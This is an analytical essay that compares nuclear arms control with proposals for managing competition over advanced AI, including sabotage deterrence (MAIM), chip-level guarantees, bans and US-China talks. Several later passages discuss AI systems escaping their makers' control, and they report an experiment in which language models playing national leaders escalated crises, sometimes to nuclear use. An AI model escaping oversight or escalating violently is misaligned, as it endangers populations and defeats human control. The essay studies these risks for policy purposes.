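Published estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war differ widely. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, made one of the simplest in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted one crisis on the scale of Cuba in about 50 years, or 2 per cent a year. He then assumed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that this use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying the three numbers gives a risk of full-scale war between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year, excluding every other route to war.

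Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a more elaborate model in the journal *Science & Global Security* in 2013. It covered only the danger that Russia or the United States might mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch its missiles in response. Their central estimate was about 1 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range of about 0.02 to 7 per cent, a factor of 350.

For a 2024 report, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 110 specialists and 41 people with strong forecasting records how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist put the chance at 5 per cent and the median forecaster at 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, those figures come to roughly 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year.

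These numbers do not all describe the same event, and each depends on somebody's judgement of how close past crises came to nuclear war, because there has never been one between nuclear-armed states. President Kennedy, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen, put the odds of war over Cuba at "between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, who attended the same meetings, later wrote that the risk of nuclear escalation may have been as large as one in a hundred. Their estimates differ by a factor of at least 30, so a model that uses this number as an input cannot be precise.

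The absence of nuclear war is evidence that the risk is low, but it is weaker evidence than people tend to think. Two hostile countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk had been a constant 4 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would have been only about 4 per cent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, 93 per cent. The record therefore favours a risk of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one, yet the table shows that the difference between them determines whether a century of deterrence is a tolerable gamble.

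### Stability or luck

Historians disagree about what kept the peace. John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Long Peace* (1986), gave nuclear deterrence much of the credit, along with reconnaissance satellites and the simplicity of a world with two great powers. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, found the military records he studied for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) much less reassuring.

On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the take-off signal instead. Pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles, believing that the war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

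Optimists can point out that the planes did not take off, and that interceptors over Wisconsin would still have been several mistakes away from a war with the Soviet Union, while pessimists can reply that nobody had planned for the officer's car. Counting such incidents does not settle how dangerous the period was, because the total risk depends on how likely each one was to cause war. Ten incidents that each had a 5 per cent chance of causing war would together have carried a 40 per cent chance of war. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, the total would have been 1 per cent.

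Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, has argued that officials and scholars mistake luck for control. If an outcome depended on something that nobody in charge knew about or could influence, it is not evidence that their policy worked. He is right, and this weakens any claim that the doctrine has proved itself. But it is an odd argument for giving up arms control. Forces that can survive an attack give a president time to wait when an alarm sounds, and the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 gave each a way to ask the other what was happening. If the world was lucky in 1962, that was more reason to want both, though it also weakens the case that such measures are enough.

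### What has happened to the weapons

The most obvious reply to this charge is that most of the weapons are gone. The Federation of American Scientists puts the peak at about 70,000 warheads, in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12,241 in January 2025, of which about 9,600 were in military stockpiles and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. The total has therefore fallen by more than four-fifths in under 40 years. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces abolished whole classes of American and Soviet missiles, including the SS-20 and the Pershing II.

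It is harder to say how much credit the doctrine of stability deserves. The world total of nuclear weapons kept rising for 14 years after the 1972 agreements, and it fell when Soviet politics changed. Some of the largest cuts were made without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts within days. This was close to the reciprocal restraint that Schelling had recommended, but it served the older goal of disarmament.

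The fall in numbers is also not enough to show that the risk halves every decade. It affects the damage a war could do more clearly than the chance of one. SIPRI counted about 2,100 of the remaining warheads on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian, and a false alarm is dangerous whether there are 2,100 such warheads or 10,000. The decline may also be over. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement on behalf of campaign groups, noted that China was still expanding its arsenal, that France had just announced an increase, and that American officials were lobbying to put more warheads on existing missiles.

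### A game played against everyone else

The political charge predates the fall in weapon numbers. Its best-known author was Alva Myrdal, a diplomat who ran Swedish disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and spent 12 years negotiating in Geneva. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were partners in a cynical game against the rest of the world, adopting half-measures that gave an illusion of progress and allowed their competition to continue. The Kirkus Reviews review of the book quotes her description of the 1972 agreements as "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race".

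Warhead numbers soon grew, which supported her argument. Even Krepon, a supporter of arms control, wrote for the Center for Nonproliferation Studies that the treaties had codified assured destruction by "permitting huge offensive nuclear arsenals" and banning national defences.

Myrdal's own standard was less radical than the title of her book suggests. When she accepted the Nobel Peace Prize, she said in *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence* (1982) that both superpowers had possessed enough weapons to deter each other since about 1960. She said experts generally agreed that some 400 missiles were enough, and that everything beyond that had only added instability. Four hundred is also the number of delivered warheads that met McNamara's test for assured destruction. So Myrdal accepted his arithmetic, at least as a description of what deterrence required, and objected that the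 superpowers had kept building after they had enough. She was too quick to say that every further missile made things worse, since by Schelling's test some do not.

Reviewing Alva Myrdal's *The Game of Disarmament* in Slavic Review, Joseph Kruzel of Duke University objected that it presented no dilemmas to trouble right-thinking people. Reducing the risk of war may conflict with reducing the damage if war comes, and he asked whether readers would prefer a tiny chance of catastrophic destruction or a larger chance of tolerable destruction. He also thought she passed over the difference between Soviet secrecy and American openness, which did more than anything else to limit what the two countries could agree on. These are fair points, but they do not address her complaint about who made the choice. Her own country, Sweden, would have suffered from a war between the superpowers but had no say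 in how they weighed the two risks.

The peace researcher Mary Kaldor took the idea further in her book *The Imaginary War* and returned to it in an essay for Uppsala University (2026). She argued that deterrence kept the idea of war alive in Europe through exercises, spy stories and periodic scares, and that this imaginary war helped each superpower justify its position. Her argument is about legitimacy, so a long peace does not refute it. But it is very hard to test, because nobody can observe how Europeans would have seen the Soviet Union without the missiles.

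### Did arms control displace abolition?

Neil Cooper, a British scholar of the arms trade, questioned whether disarmament had disappeared. In *Putting Disarmament Back in the Frame* (2006), he argued that writers on security had dismissed it as a failed utopian project while governments went on practising it selectively. Powerful states disarmed weaker ones, or restricted what they could buy, and kept their own advantages. Iraq after its defeat in 1991 is an example. On this account, strong states practise arms control with one another and impose disarmament on the weak. Cooper and Mutimer (2011), in *Arms Control for the 21st Century*, added that scholars had spent two decades rethinking security while paying little attention to arms.

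In *The Birth of Nuclear Eternity*, Pelopidas disputes the belief that everyone has always thought nuclear weapons were here to stay. He argues that people's ideas of the future narrowed in the 1960s, usually remembered as a decade of liberation, and that this put nuclear weapons beyond democratic choice. In his terms, a future without nuclear weapons may be absent, meaning that people do not imagine it; inconsistent, meaning that what they imagine contradicts itself; or disconnected, meaning that they imagine no path to it from the present. The 1972 treaty fits the third description fairly well, since its preamble named general and complete disarmament as a goal, but its articles regulated equipment such as radars without setting out a path to that goal.

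The early history supports Pelopidas's point that the belief in the bomb's permanence was not inevitable, since governments once treated abolition as the natural goal. But it also counts against the charge, because governments gave up on abolition in 1955, five years before the Daedalus issue. Schelling and his colleagues were offering something to do after the plans for abolition had failed, and did not defeat a workable one.

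A more modest version of the charge survives this objection. Once stability became the accepted test, people who wanted deep cuts had to show that the cuts would make deterrence more stable. *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, a University of Maryland study of twenty-first-century arms control, describes advocates arguing this way after the Cold War and concludes that the framework has become "more of a hindrance than a help". Maurer finds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments usually pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together, which suggests that the goals could coexist. Still, they did not have equal standing, because officials had to justify a reduction that weakened deterrence but not a stable arsenal with no end date.

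Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, traced the problem further back, to the question of whose survival a security policy is meant to protect. In the years after 1945, scientists and some officials described the bomb as a threat to humanity that called for international control, but as the rivalry hardened, each government came to describe it as a threat from the other side that called for more bombs of its own. Sears used the term "macrosecuritization" for treating something as a danger to all of humanity that justifies exceptional measures, and he studied why great powers so often fail to do this. Mutual deterrence fits his account of that failure, because each government protects its own country by threatening to kill a large part of humanity, and the species survives only if neither carries out its threat. But Sears blamed great-power rivalry, and international control had failed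 by the late 1940s, long before anyone had a doctrine of strategic stability to replace it.

Defenders of deterrence usually reply that abolition was never a real option. Keith Payne, quoted at length in a *Literature Review* (2023) in the Journal of Policy & Strategy, calls the hope of replacing deterrence with disarmament a "Grand Illusion". He says he appreciates the vision of a cooperative world order and doubts only that it is plausible. The unsolved problems of hidden stockpiles, rearmament and enforcement support his doubt for now. They are weaker evidence that no route to disarmament exists, especially if governments have seldom paid anyone to look for one.

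### The duty to negotiate

Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). It allows only five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, to have nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that the duty includes concluding the negotiations.

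Myrdal had objected to the bargain before anyone signed it. In 1966 she asked why "Thou shalt not carry nuclear weapons", if it was to be an eleventh commandment, should apply only to some. The following year, in a paper described in the Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, she argued that countries such as Sweden, which could have built a bomb, deserved something in return for giving up the option. Her delegation proposed combining the treaty with a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to the production of material for weapons, which would have bound the nuclear powers as well. The nuclear powers got the treaty without the other two measures, neither of which is in force today.

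Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the nuclear powers some latitude, because it sets no date and a country can negotiate in good faith without reaching agreement. The preamble, which a speaker quotes in the Hudson Institute's *Tomorrow's Disarmament Debates* (2010), refers to easing international tension and strengthening trust "in order to facilitate" the elimination of nuclear weapons. A government can read this to mean that relations have to improve first. But if every nuclear power reads it that way, none has to negotiate while relations are bad, which is when the danger is greatest.

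The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third time running they failed to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on it, but Iran refused and complained that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, then sought a procedural agreement on strengthening future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

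The conference collapsed over Iran, so the document it failed to adopt is better evidence about arms control than the collapse itself. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear powers, which were quarrelling about almost everything else, working together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. It called for "constructive dialogue" that could help future discussions of arms control, which might in turn help progress towards disarmament, but it did not commit the five to resume negotiations. The majority did save a passage urging the nuclear powers to ratify the 1996 test ban treaty, despite American attempts to delete the passage.

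Christopher Yeaw, the American representative, acknowledged that all five powers had responsibilities under Article VI, and said this was why Washington had proposed multilateral talks on "strategic stability and arms control". In effect, he offered talks about stability as a way of meeting a duty to disarm, which is the substitution that Myrdal and Pelopidas complain of. China's Sun Xiaobo dismissed the proposal as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to pass its responsibilities to others.

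The draft also showed Cooper's asymmetry, since it said what one country without nuclear weapons could never do and left the five countries that have them almost free. But an unequal rule can still be worth having. The Wilson Center paper, which is critical of the treaty, concedes that it has been fairly successful at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. More nuclear powers would mean more pairs of governments that might misread each other in a crisis. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that rhetorical support for the treaty remained strong but follow-through was weak. The parties will next review the treaty in 2031.

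### Who the arms controllers worked for

The institutional charge comes from Benjamin Wilson, the historian who traced the idea of stability to Keynesian economics. Wilson (2025), in *Strange Stability*, turned to the people who promoted that idea. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, he said that the scientists who advised on arms control represented powerful institutions, including very successful weapons contractors, though Americans remember them as independent thinkers who restrained the military. He said they "always argued for" more research and development, and spent a great deal of energy arguing that disarmament was utopian and destabilising, a conclusion he called very convenient for the organisations behind them.

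Wilson calls the resulting position "development without deployment", according to Matias (2026), a technology policy researcher whose *Strange Stability* is an admiring account of the book. The scientists advised the government and campaigned against deploying certain weapons, while some of them worked privately for the companies that made those weapons. Publishers Weekly's review, *Strange Stability*, called the book eye-opening and stressed the financial incentive. The advisers' weapons work was no secret. *Advice and Dissent*, a much earlier book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, had already reported that most of the outside experts Eisenhower consulted after Sputnik had worked on weapons. Wilson added the argument that this connection shaped what they recommended.

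His most disputed example is the 1968 *Scientific American* article in which Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained why the Sentinel missile defence would fail. According to Matias, Wilson found that they had submitted a draft supporting the system and that the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it. Wilson also says both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. He repeated the argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2026, under a headline saying that they had served the missile defence system they publicly criticised. The *Bulletin*'s page on Bethe lists four replies, from von Hippel, the security scholar Herbert Lin, Garwin's son Tom and the historian Barton Bernstein.

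Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, examined the documents. A presidential science committee wrote in 1960 that there "may be valid arguments" concerning an early missile defence, but Wilson reported that there were valid arguments. Wilson also wrote that Bethe had recommended $335 million for missile defence that year, but Bernstein thought Bethe's letter was ambiguous and might have endorsed a cut of $63 million. Wilson quoted a 1965 panel that favoured further design and research but left out its warning that deployment might be to the "long-term net disadvantage of the United States".

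Bernstein's best evidence that Garwin did not hide his work on missile defence is a letter Garwin sent to every US senator in July 1969 opposing Safeguard, Sentinel's successor. In it Garwin wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." Bernstein also doubted that Garwin, who worked for IBM, had consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952. Other historians cannot easily check the most important papers in Bethe's case, because the government has closed his archive to researchers.

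These objections seriously weaken the suggestion that the two physicists deceived the public, but they do less to weaken the claim about policy. Garwin's letter confirms that he had helped to develop missile defence and opposed deploying it. There were honest reasons to hold that position. Research could show whether a defence would work, and it insured the United States against a Soviet breakthrough. Garwin was also willing to face consequences for his opinions. *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, von Hippel's obituary in Peace Magazine, describes how he publicly opposed the Nixon administration over both missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

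The treaties offer mixed support for the claim that arms controllers always protected research. The ABM Treaty restricted the development and testing of some defences as well as their deployment. Bethe and Jerome Wiesner both wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, which would have restricted the weapons laboratories more than almost any other measure. But the treaty signed in 1963 still allowed underground testing, and the United States carried out about twice as many tests after it as before. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their support for the treaty conditional on an active testing programme and well-funded laboratories. This outcome fits Wilson's account, even though several of the leading scientists had wanted something else.

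If states may keep developing weapons, they can undermine a stable balance even when all of them act in good faith. Engineers developed multiple warheads partly to counter missile defences, and von Hippel's obituary of Garwin notes that fear of those defences led to the warheads' deployment. The 1972 treaty removed most of the defences, but the destabilising warheads stayed. An agreement that limits current weapons but not research will need replacing each time the research succeeds.

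Wilson's remark about convenience does not refute the argument against disarmament, because a small hidden stock of weapons would matter more in a disarmed world no matter who paid the person who first pointed this out. Funding does affect which questions get answered. Officials had long resisted a complete test ban partly because small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. Myrdal persuaded the Swedish government, which had no bomb or weapons laboratory to protect, to pay for a seismic station at Hagfors. By her account, the station allowed Sweden to monitor even the smallest underground tests and publish the results.

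## Proposals to stabilise competition over AI rather than halt it

With artificial intelligence, governments can similarly try either to stop anyone from building the most dangerous systems or to make competition over them less likely to end in disaster. The main worry is superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country might use it to dominate every other country, or might lose control of it and endanger them all. Several recent proposals for managing this danger openly borrow ideas from the arms controllers.

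### Sabotage as a deterrent

Of these proposals, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) imitates nuclear deterrence most closely. It argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence alone before it succeeded, because that power would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argues that it already exists by default.

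A government would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each side would make these steps known in advance, so that neither mistook a small attack for the start of a war.

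Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to build data centres buried beyond the reach of missiles, and they compare this to the ABM Treaty. A buried data centre would let its owner escape the other side's threat, as a working missile defence would. Building one would take three to five times as long as an ordinary data centre, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. They still want an agreement because even a rumour of such a project might alarm a rival.

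*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses nuclear arms control as a template for military AI and cites MAIM as a prominent example. Fujimoto and Benz chose the nuclear comparison partly because it offers the longest record of hostile powers reaching agreements they could verify, and partly because AI researchers already know the basic ideas. That familiarity makes the comparison convenient but does not show that it is sound. Francis Gavin, who doubts that the nuclear lessons were ever as clear as strategists claimed, has warned against applying them to new technology.

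Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge important differences. Private companies lead AI development, small laboratories can make advances, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. They therefore suspect it is too early for treaties and recommend starting with measures that make each side's military AI easier for the other to understand.

### Guarantees built into chips

Each side could also prove that it is keeping its promises, rather than leave its projects exposed to sabotage. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a "guarantee processor" to each powerful AI chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could confirm what the chip has been doing, or block uses that an agreement prohibits.

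Rivals would have to trust whoever designed the processor. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and Chinese engineers would look for similar weaknesses in the processor. To address this, each bloc could make its own processor, and every chip would carry both and lock if their outputs disagreed. Neither bloc could then cheat without the other's help, though both would still have to trust the casing around the two processors.

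Inspectors would also examine finished chips at random. If they checked one in every 1,000, the chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 10,000 compromised chips it would be over 99.99 per cent, so a government could hardly equip a large secret data centre with such chips without being caught. A single compromised chip, which may be enough to steal a finished model, would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of being picked.

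A small hidden stock therefore matters less for training AI than for nuclear weapons. A government could dominate a disarmed world with twenty hidden warheads, but twenty hidden chips would be almost useless for training a leading model. This difference will shrink if better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. A government could also stockpile chips that lack the new processor, so inspectors would have to keep a register of those too.

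Governments could use the processors to preserve a balance of power, enforce safety rules or police a complete ban, so rivals would still have to decide what to promise each other.

### Bans and pauses

A ban on superintelligence is the nearest counterpart to disarmament. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

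Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That month Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

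Nuclear disarmers want governments to destroy weapons they already have. A ban on superintelligence would stop laboratories from building something none of them has announced, so in this respect it is more like a ban on testing. This weakens the first step of the argument against disarmament, because nobody has yet shown how to build a superintelligence, whereas everyone knows that a nuclear bomb can be built. Ordinary AI research could supply more of the missing knowledge every year, which is a reason for a ban to cover precursors too.

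Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would prohibit, such as hacking, and because nobody could verify compliance. Each government would continue its own work for fear that the other was working in secret. But poor verification is a problem for MAIM too, because a government has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to sabotage it. Their stronger point is that a treaty needs enforcement, which the threat of sabotage could provide. If MAIM delayed superintelligence, as they hope, it would act as an unsigned ban whose terms each government set for the other.

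Another weakness of a ban in the United States alone is that it would not bind Chinese laboratories. The United States would still give up less than under Fromm's proposal for unilateral disarmament, because it would keep its armed forces, its existing AI and its ability to sabotage a foreign AI project.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase described their relations as a whole, including trade,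 and had little to do with the incentive to strike first.

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials had held the first round of the dialogue by late September, even as Trump publicly rejected new guardrails. After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one refers to "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI, because Trump prefers that name for the technology in general. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs.

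US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert.

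The most recent understanding concerns weapons. In an interview after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, but he also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second version would permit far more than the first. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by late November how the agreement would work.

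Some evidence suggests that a rule requiring a human decision is needed. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear escalation. Those models are now long out of date, but a 2025 study of 12 newer ones had similar results. The rule would help only if the person had the time and information to overrule the machine.

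Both governments are still competing. On 16 November, days before the two leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Bessent told the same interviewer that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So far their agreements are more like the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than the ABM Treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

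### A project as hostage

Under MAIM, each side's hostage is an AI project, with its computers, its software and months of work. This answers much of Brennan's moral objection to assured destruction, because if deterrence failed, a country might lose a data centre instead of half its population. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to put large data centres far from cities so that even a bombing raid would spare most civilians.

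The threat of sabotage is weaker than the threat of nuclear attack because the penalty is smaller. Suppose that winning the competition would be worth 1,000 points to a government and that a project costs 50. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, the project is still worth trying, because a one-in-ten chance of winning 1,000 is worth 100. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time to deter the government. If the project also risked a nuclear attack, with a loss of 10,000 points, a 10 per cent chance of that attack would deter the government even if the project were certain to succeed.

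A saboteur could strengthen the deterrent by threatening something more valuable than the project. The top of the escalation ladder allows such threats, which would make people hostages again. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that MAIM would supplement nuclear deterrence with a shared vulnerability rather than replace it.

The owner must also value the hostage, and here the owner may be a private company. A government may mind losing a company's money less than losing its own, although it would care about falling behind.

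The hardest condition to meet is that the hostage stays safe as long as its owner keeps to the terms. The superpowers largely met this condition, but a government can gain by slowing a rival's AI industry even when the rival is doing nothing dangerous, especially if the damage looks like a software fault. MAIM would give that government an excuse for ordinary industrial sabotage.

### Attacking before the project is finished

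MAIM has a partial counterpart to a second-strike capability. Wrecking a data centre does not disable the victim's hackers or missiles, so the victim can wreck the attacker's data centre in return. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a superintelligence might find a rival's submarines or stop its missiles. The rival might then be unable to retaliate, so it has to attack before the superintelligence is finished. This makes MAIM a policy of preventive attack, which is flawed by Schelling's test because it rewards whoever acts early.

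The proposal's precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, not the standoff between two nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, just as it had not attacked Soviet nuclear plants in the 1940s. They also cite Stuxnet, software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It is much harder to believe that China or the United States would bomb the other's data centres.

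Schelling thought the temptation to destroy a rival's nuclear plants would make a disarmed world unstable, whereas supporters of MAIM think much the same incentives could keep the peace. One good reason to be more hopeful is that a government can interfere with a rival's training run without killing anyone. But if the milder methods fail, it has to decide whether to destroy the rival's facilities, as it would in Schelling's disarmed world.

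A rival may also have too little time to act. Suppose a dangerous project takes 300 days, and a rival needs 60 days to notice it and another 30 to sabotage it, which leaves 210 days to spare. If AI takes over the research and makes it ten times faster, the project finishes in 30 days, a month before the rival notices it. Hendrycks and colleagues think a tenfold acceleration is possible and say it could compress a decade of AI development into a year. A government that expected this would have a reason to attack on weaker evidence.

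Good security could also weaken the deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to stop terrorists from stealing powerful models, but the same measures may also keep out foreign governments. They say that spying on most AI companies would take only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging program. If a company corrected such flaws to protect itself from criminals, its rivals might see this as the first step of a secret bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence was different in this respect, because protecting a missile that was there to retaliate reassured the other side.

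### Seeing the threshold

Radars and satellites can detect a missile launch, but a training run for a dangerous AI system may look like any other from outside the building. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections that distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary services. They suggest that AI systems could inspect sites and report only whether each one was complying, so that neither side would learn the other's secrets.

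Without something like this, a government would often attack the wrong target. Suppose 5 of a rival's 100 large projects are bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the rest. They would flag about 14 projects, of which only four or five would be dangerous.

Fujimoto and Benz compare inspecting AI with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Researchers have no comparable instrument for AI. They can partly trace how a model works internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

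The sabotage may also be hard to detect because training runs are unpredictable, which is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks. But if a government blames a software fault, it will not learn that competing can provoke sabotage. It may also suspect sabotage after an ordinary fault and attack an innocent rival.

The threat of sabotage conflicts with the new US–China incident channel, which works only if each side is willing to admit its own failures. A government that reported losing control of an AI system would also reveal that it had a system worth attacking, so it might not report the incident if it expected sabotage in response.

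### Danger from a system its maker cannot control

Unlike a nuclear weapon, a superintelligence might pursue aims that its makers never intended. The threat of sabotage can make the government responsible for the system more cautious, but that caution would not restrain a system that no longer obeyed the government. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM would help by stopping reckless projects before they reached that stage. It could stop only projects that a rival noticed and chose to attack, and it would give no government any means of controlling its own laboratories.

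A balance between states could therefore hold while the danger grew on both sides. If ten permitted projects each had a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escaping would be nearly 10 per cent. Small yearly risks of nuclear war add up in the same way.

This danger can also change whether competing makes sense at all. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers a race to artificial general intelligence, defined as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every intellectual field. It shows that the usual case for racing treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, with the values in the middle column below. The last column subtracts an invented penalty for the chance that a hurried project escapes control. The penalty is 1.5 points for each side if one races and 2 if both do.

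| What the two sides do | Value to this side, ignoring loss of control | Value to this side, including it |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only this side races | 4 | 2.5 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | −1.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |

In the middle column, racing is better whatever the other side does, but in the last column, holding back is better if the chance that the other side races is below one in four. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, like the one Schelling used for surprise attack, so anything that makes each side more confident in the other's restraint can help both. If the loss when both race were 4 instead of 2, each side should hold back even if it were certain that the other would race.

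Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that each side can influence what the other does. Their argument depends on governments believing in the danger. A government that is sure it can control its own system will still see the values in the middle column.

Governments may also knowingly accept the risk of losing control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials who think the alternative is defeat might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. Bans and chip guarantees address this danger better than sabotage because they can restrict a country's own laboratories as well as its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum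 also list preventive war as a separate danger, and a policy of sabotage could make such a war more likely while reducing the risk of losing control.

### Would the standoff end?

Critics of nuclear arms control say it made a temporary danger permanent. Matias's account of Benjamin Wilson's book draws lessons for technology policy. He does not discuss MAIM, but some of his warnings apply to it. He advises readers to watch for concepts that "conceal more than they clarify". He thinks "stability" did this in the nuclear age, and suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may do so in debates about AI. He also recognises in today's debates the argument that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society.

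Matias wants people to ask who benefits from an expert's advice. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His co-authors are Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was running Scale AI, a supplier of data to AI developers, when their paper appeared. Their strategy would allow most commercial AI to continue and calls for more chip factories in the United States. Their possible benefit from these policies is a reason to examine the argument carefully but does not show that it is wrong. Matias is equally suspicious of well-funded people who warn of an apocalypse, a group that could include supporters of a ban, and he admits that his own case for independent evaluation is partly financial.

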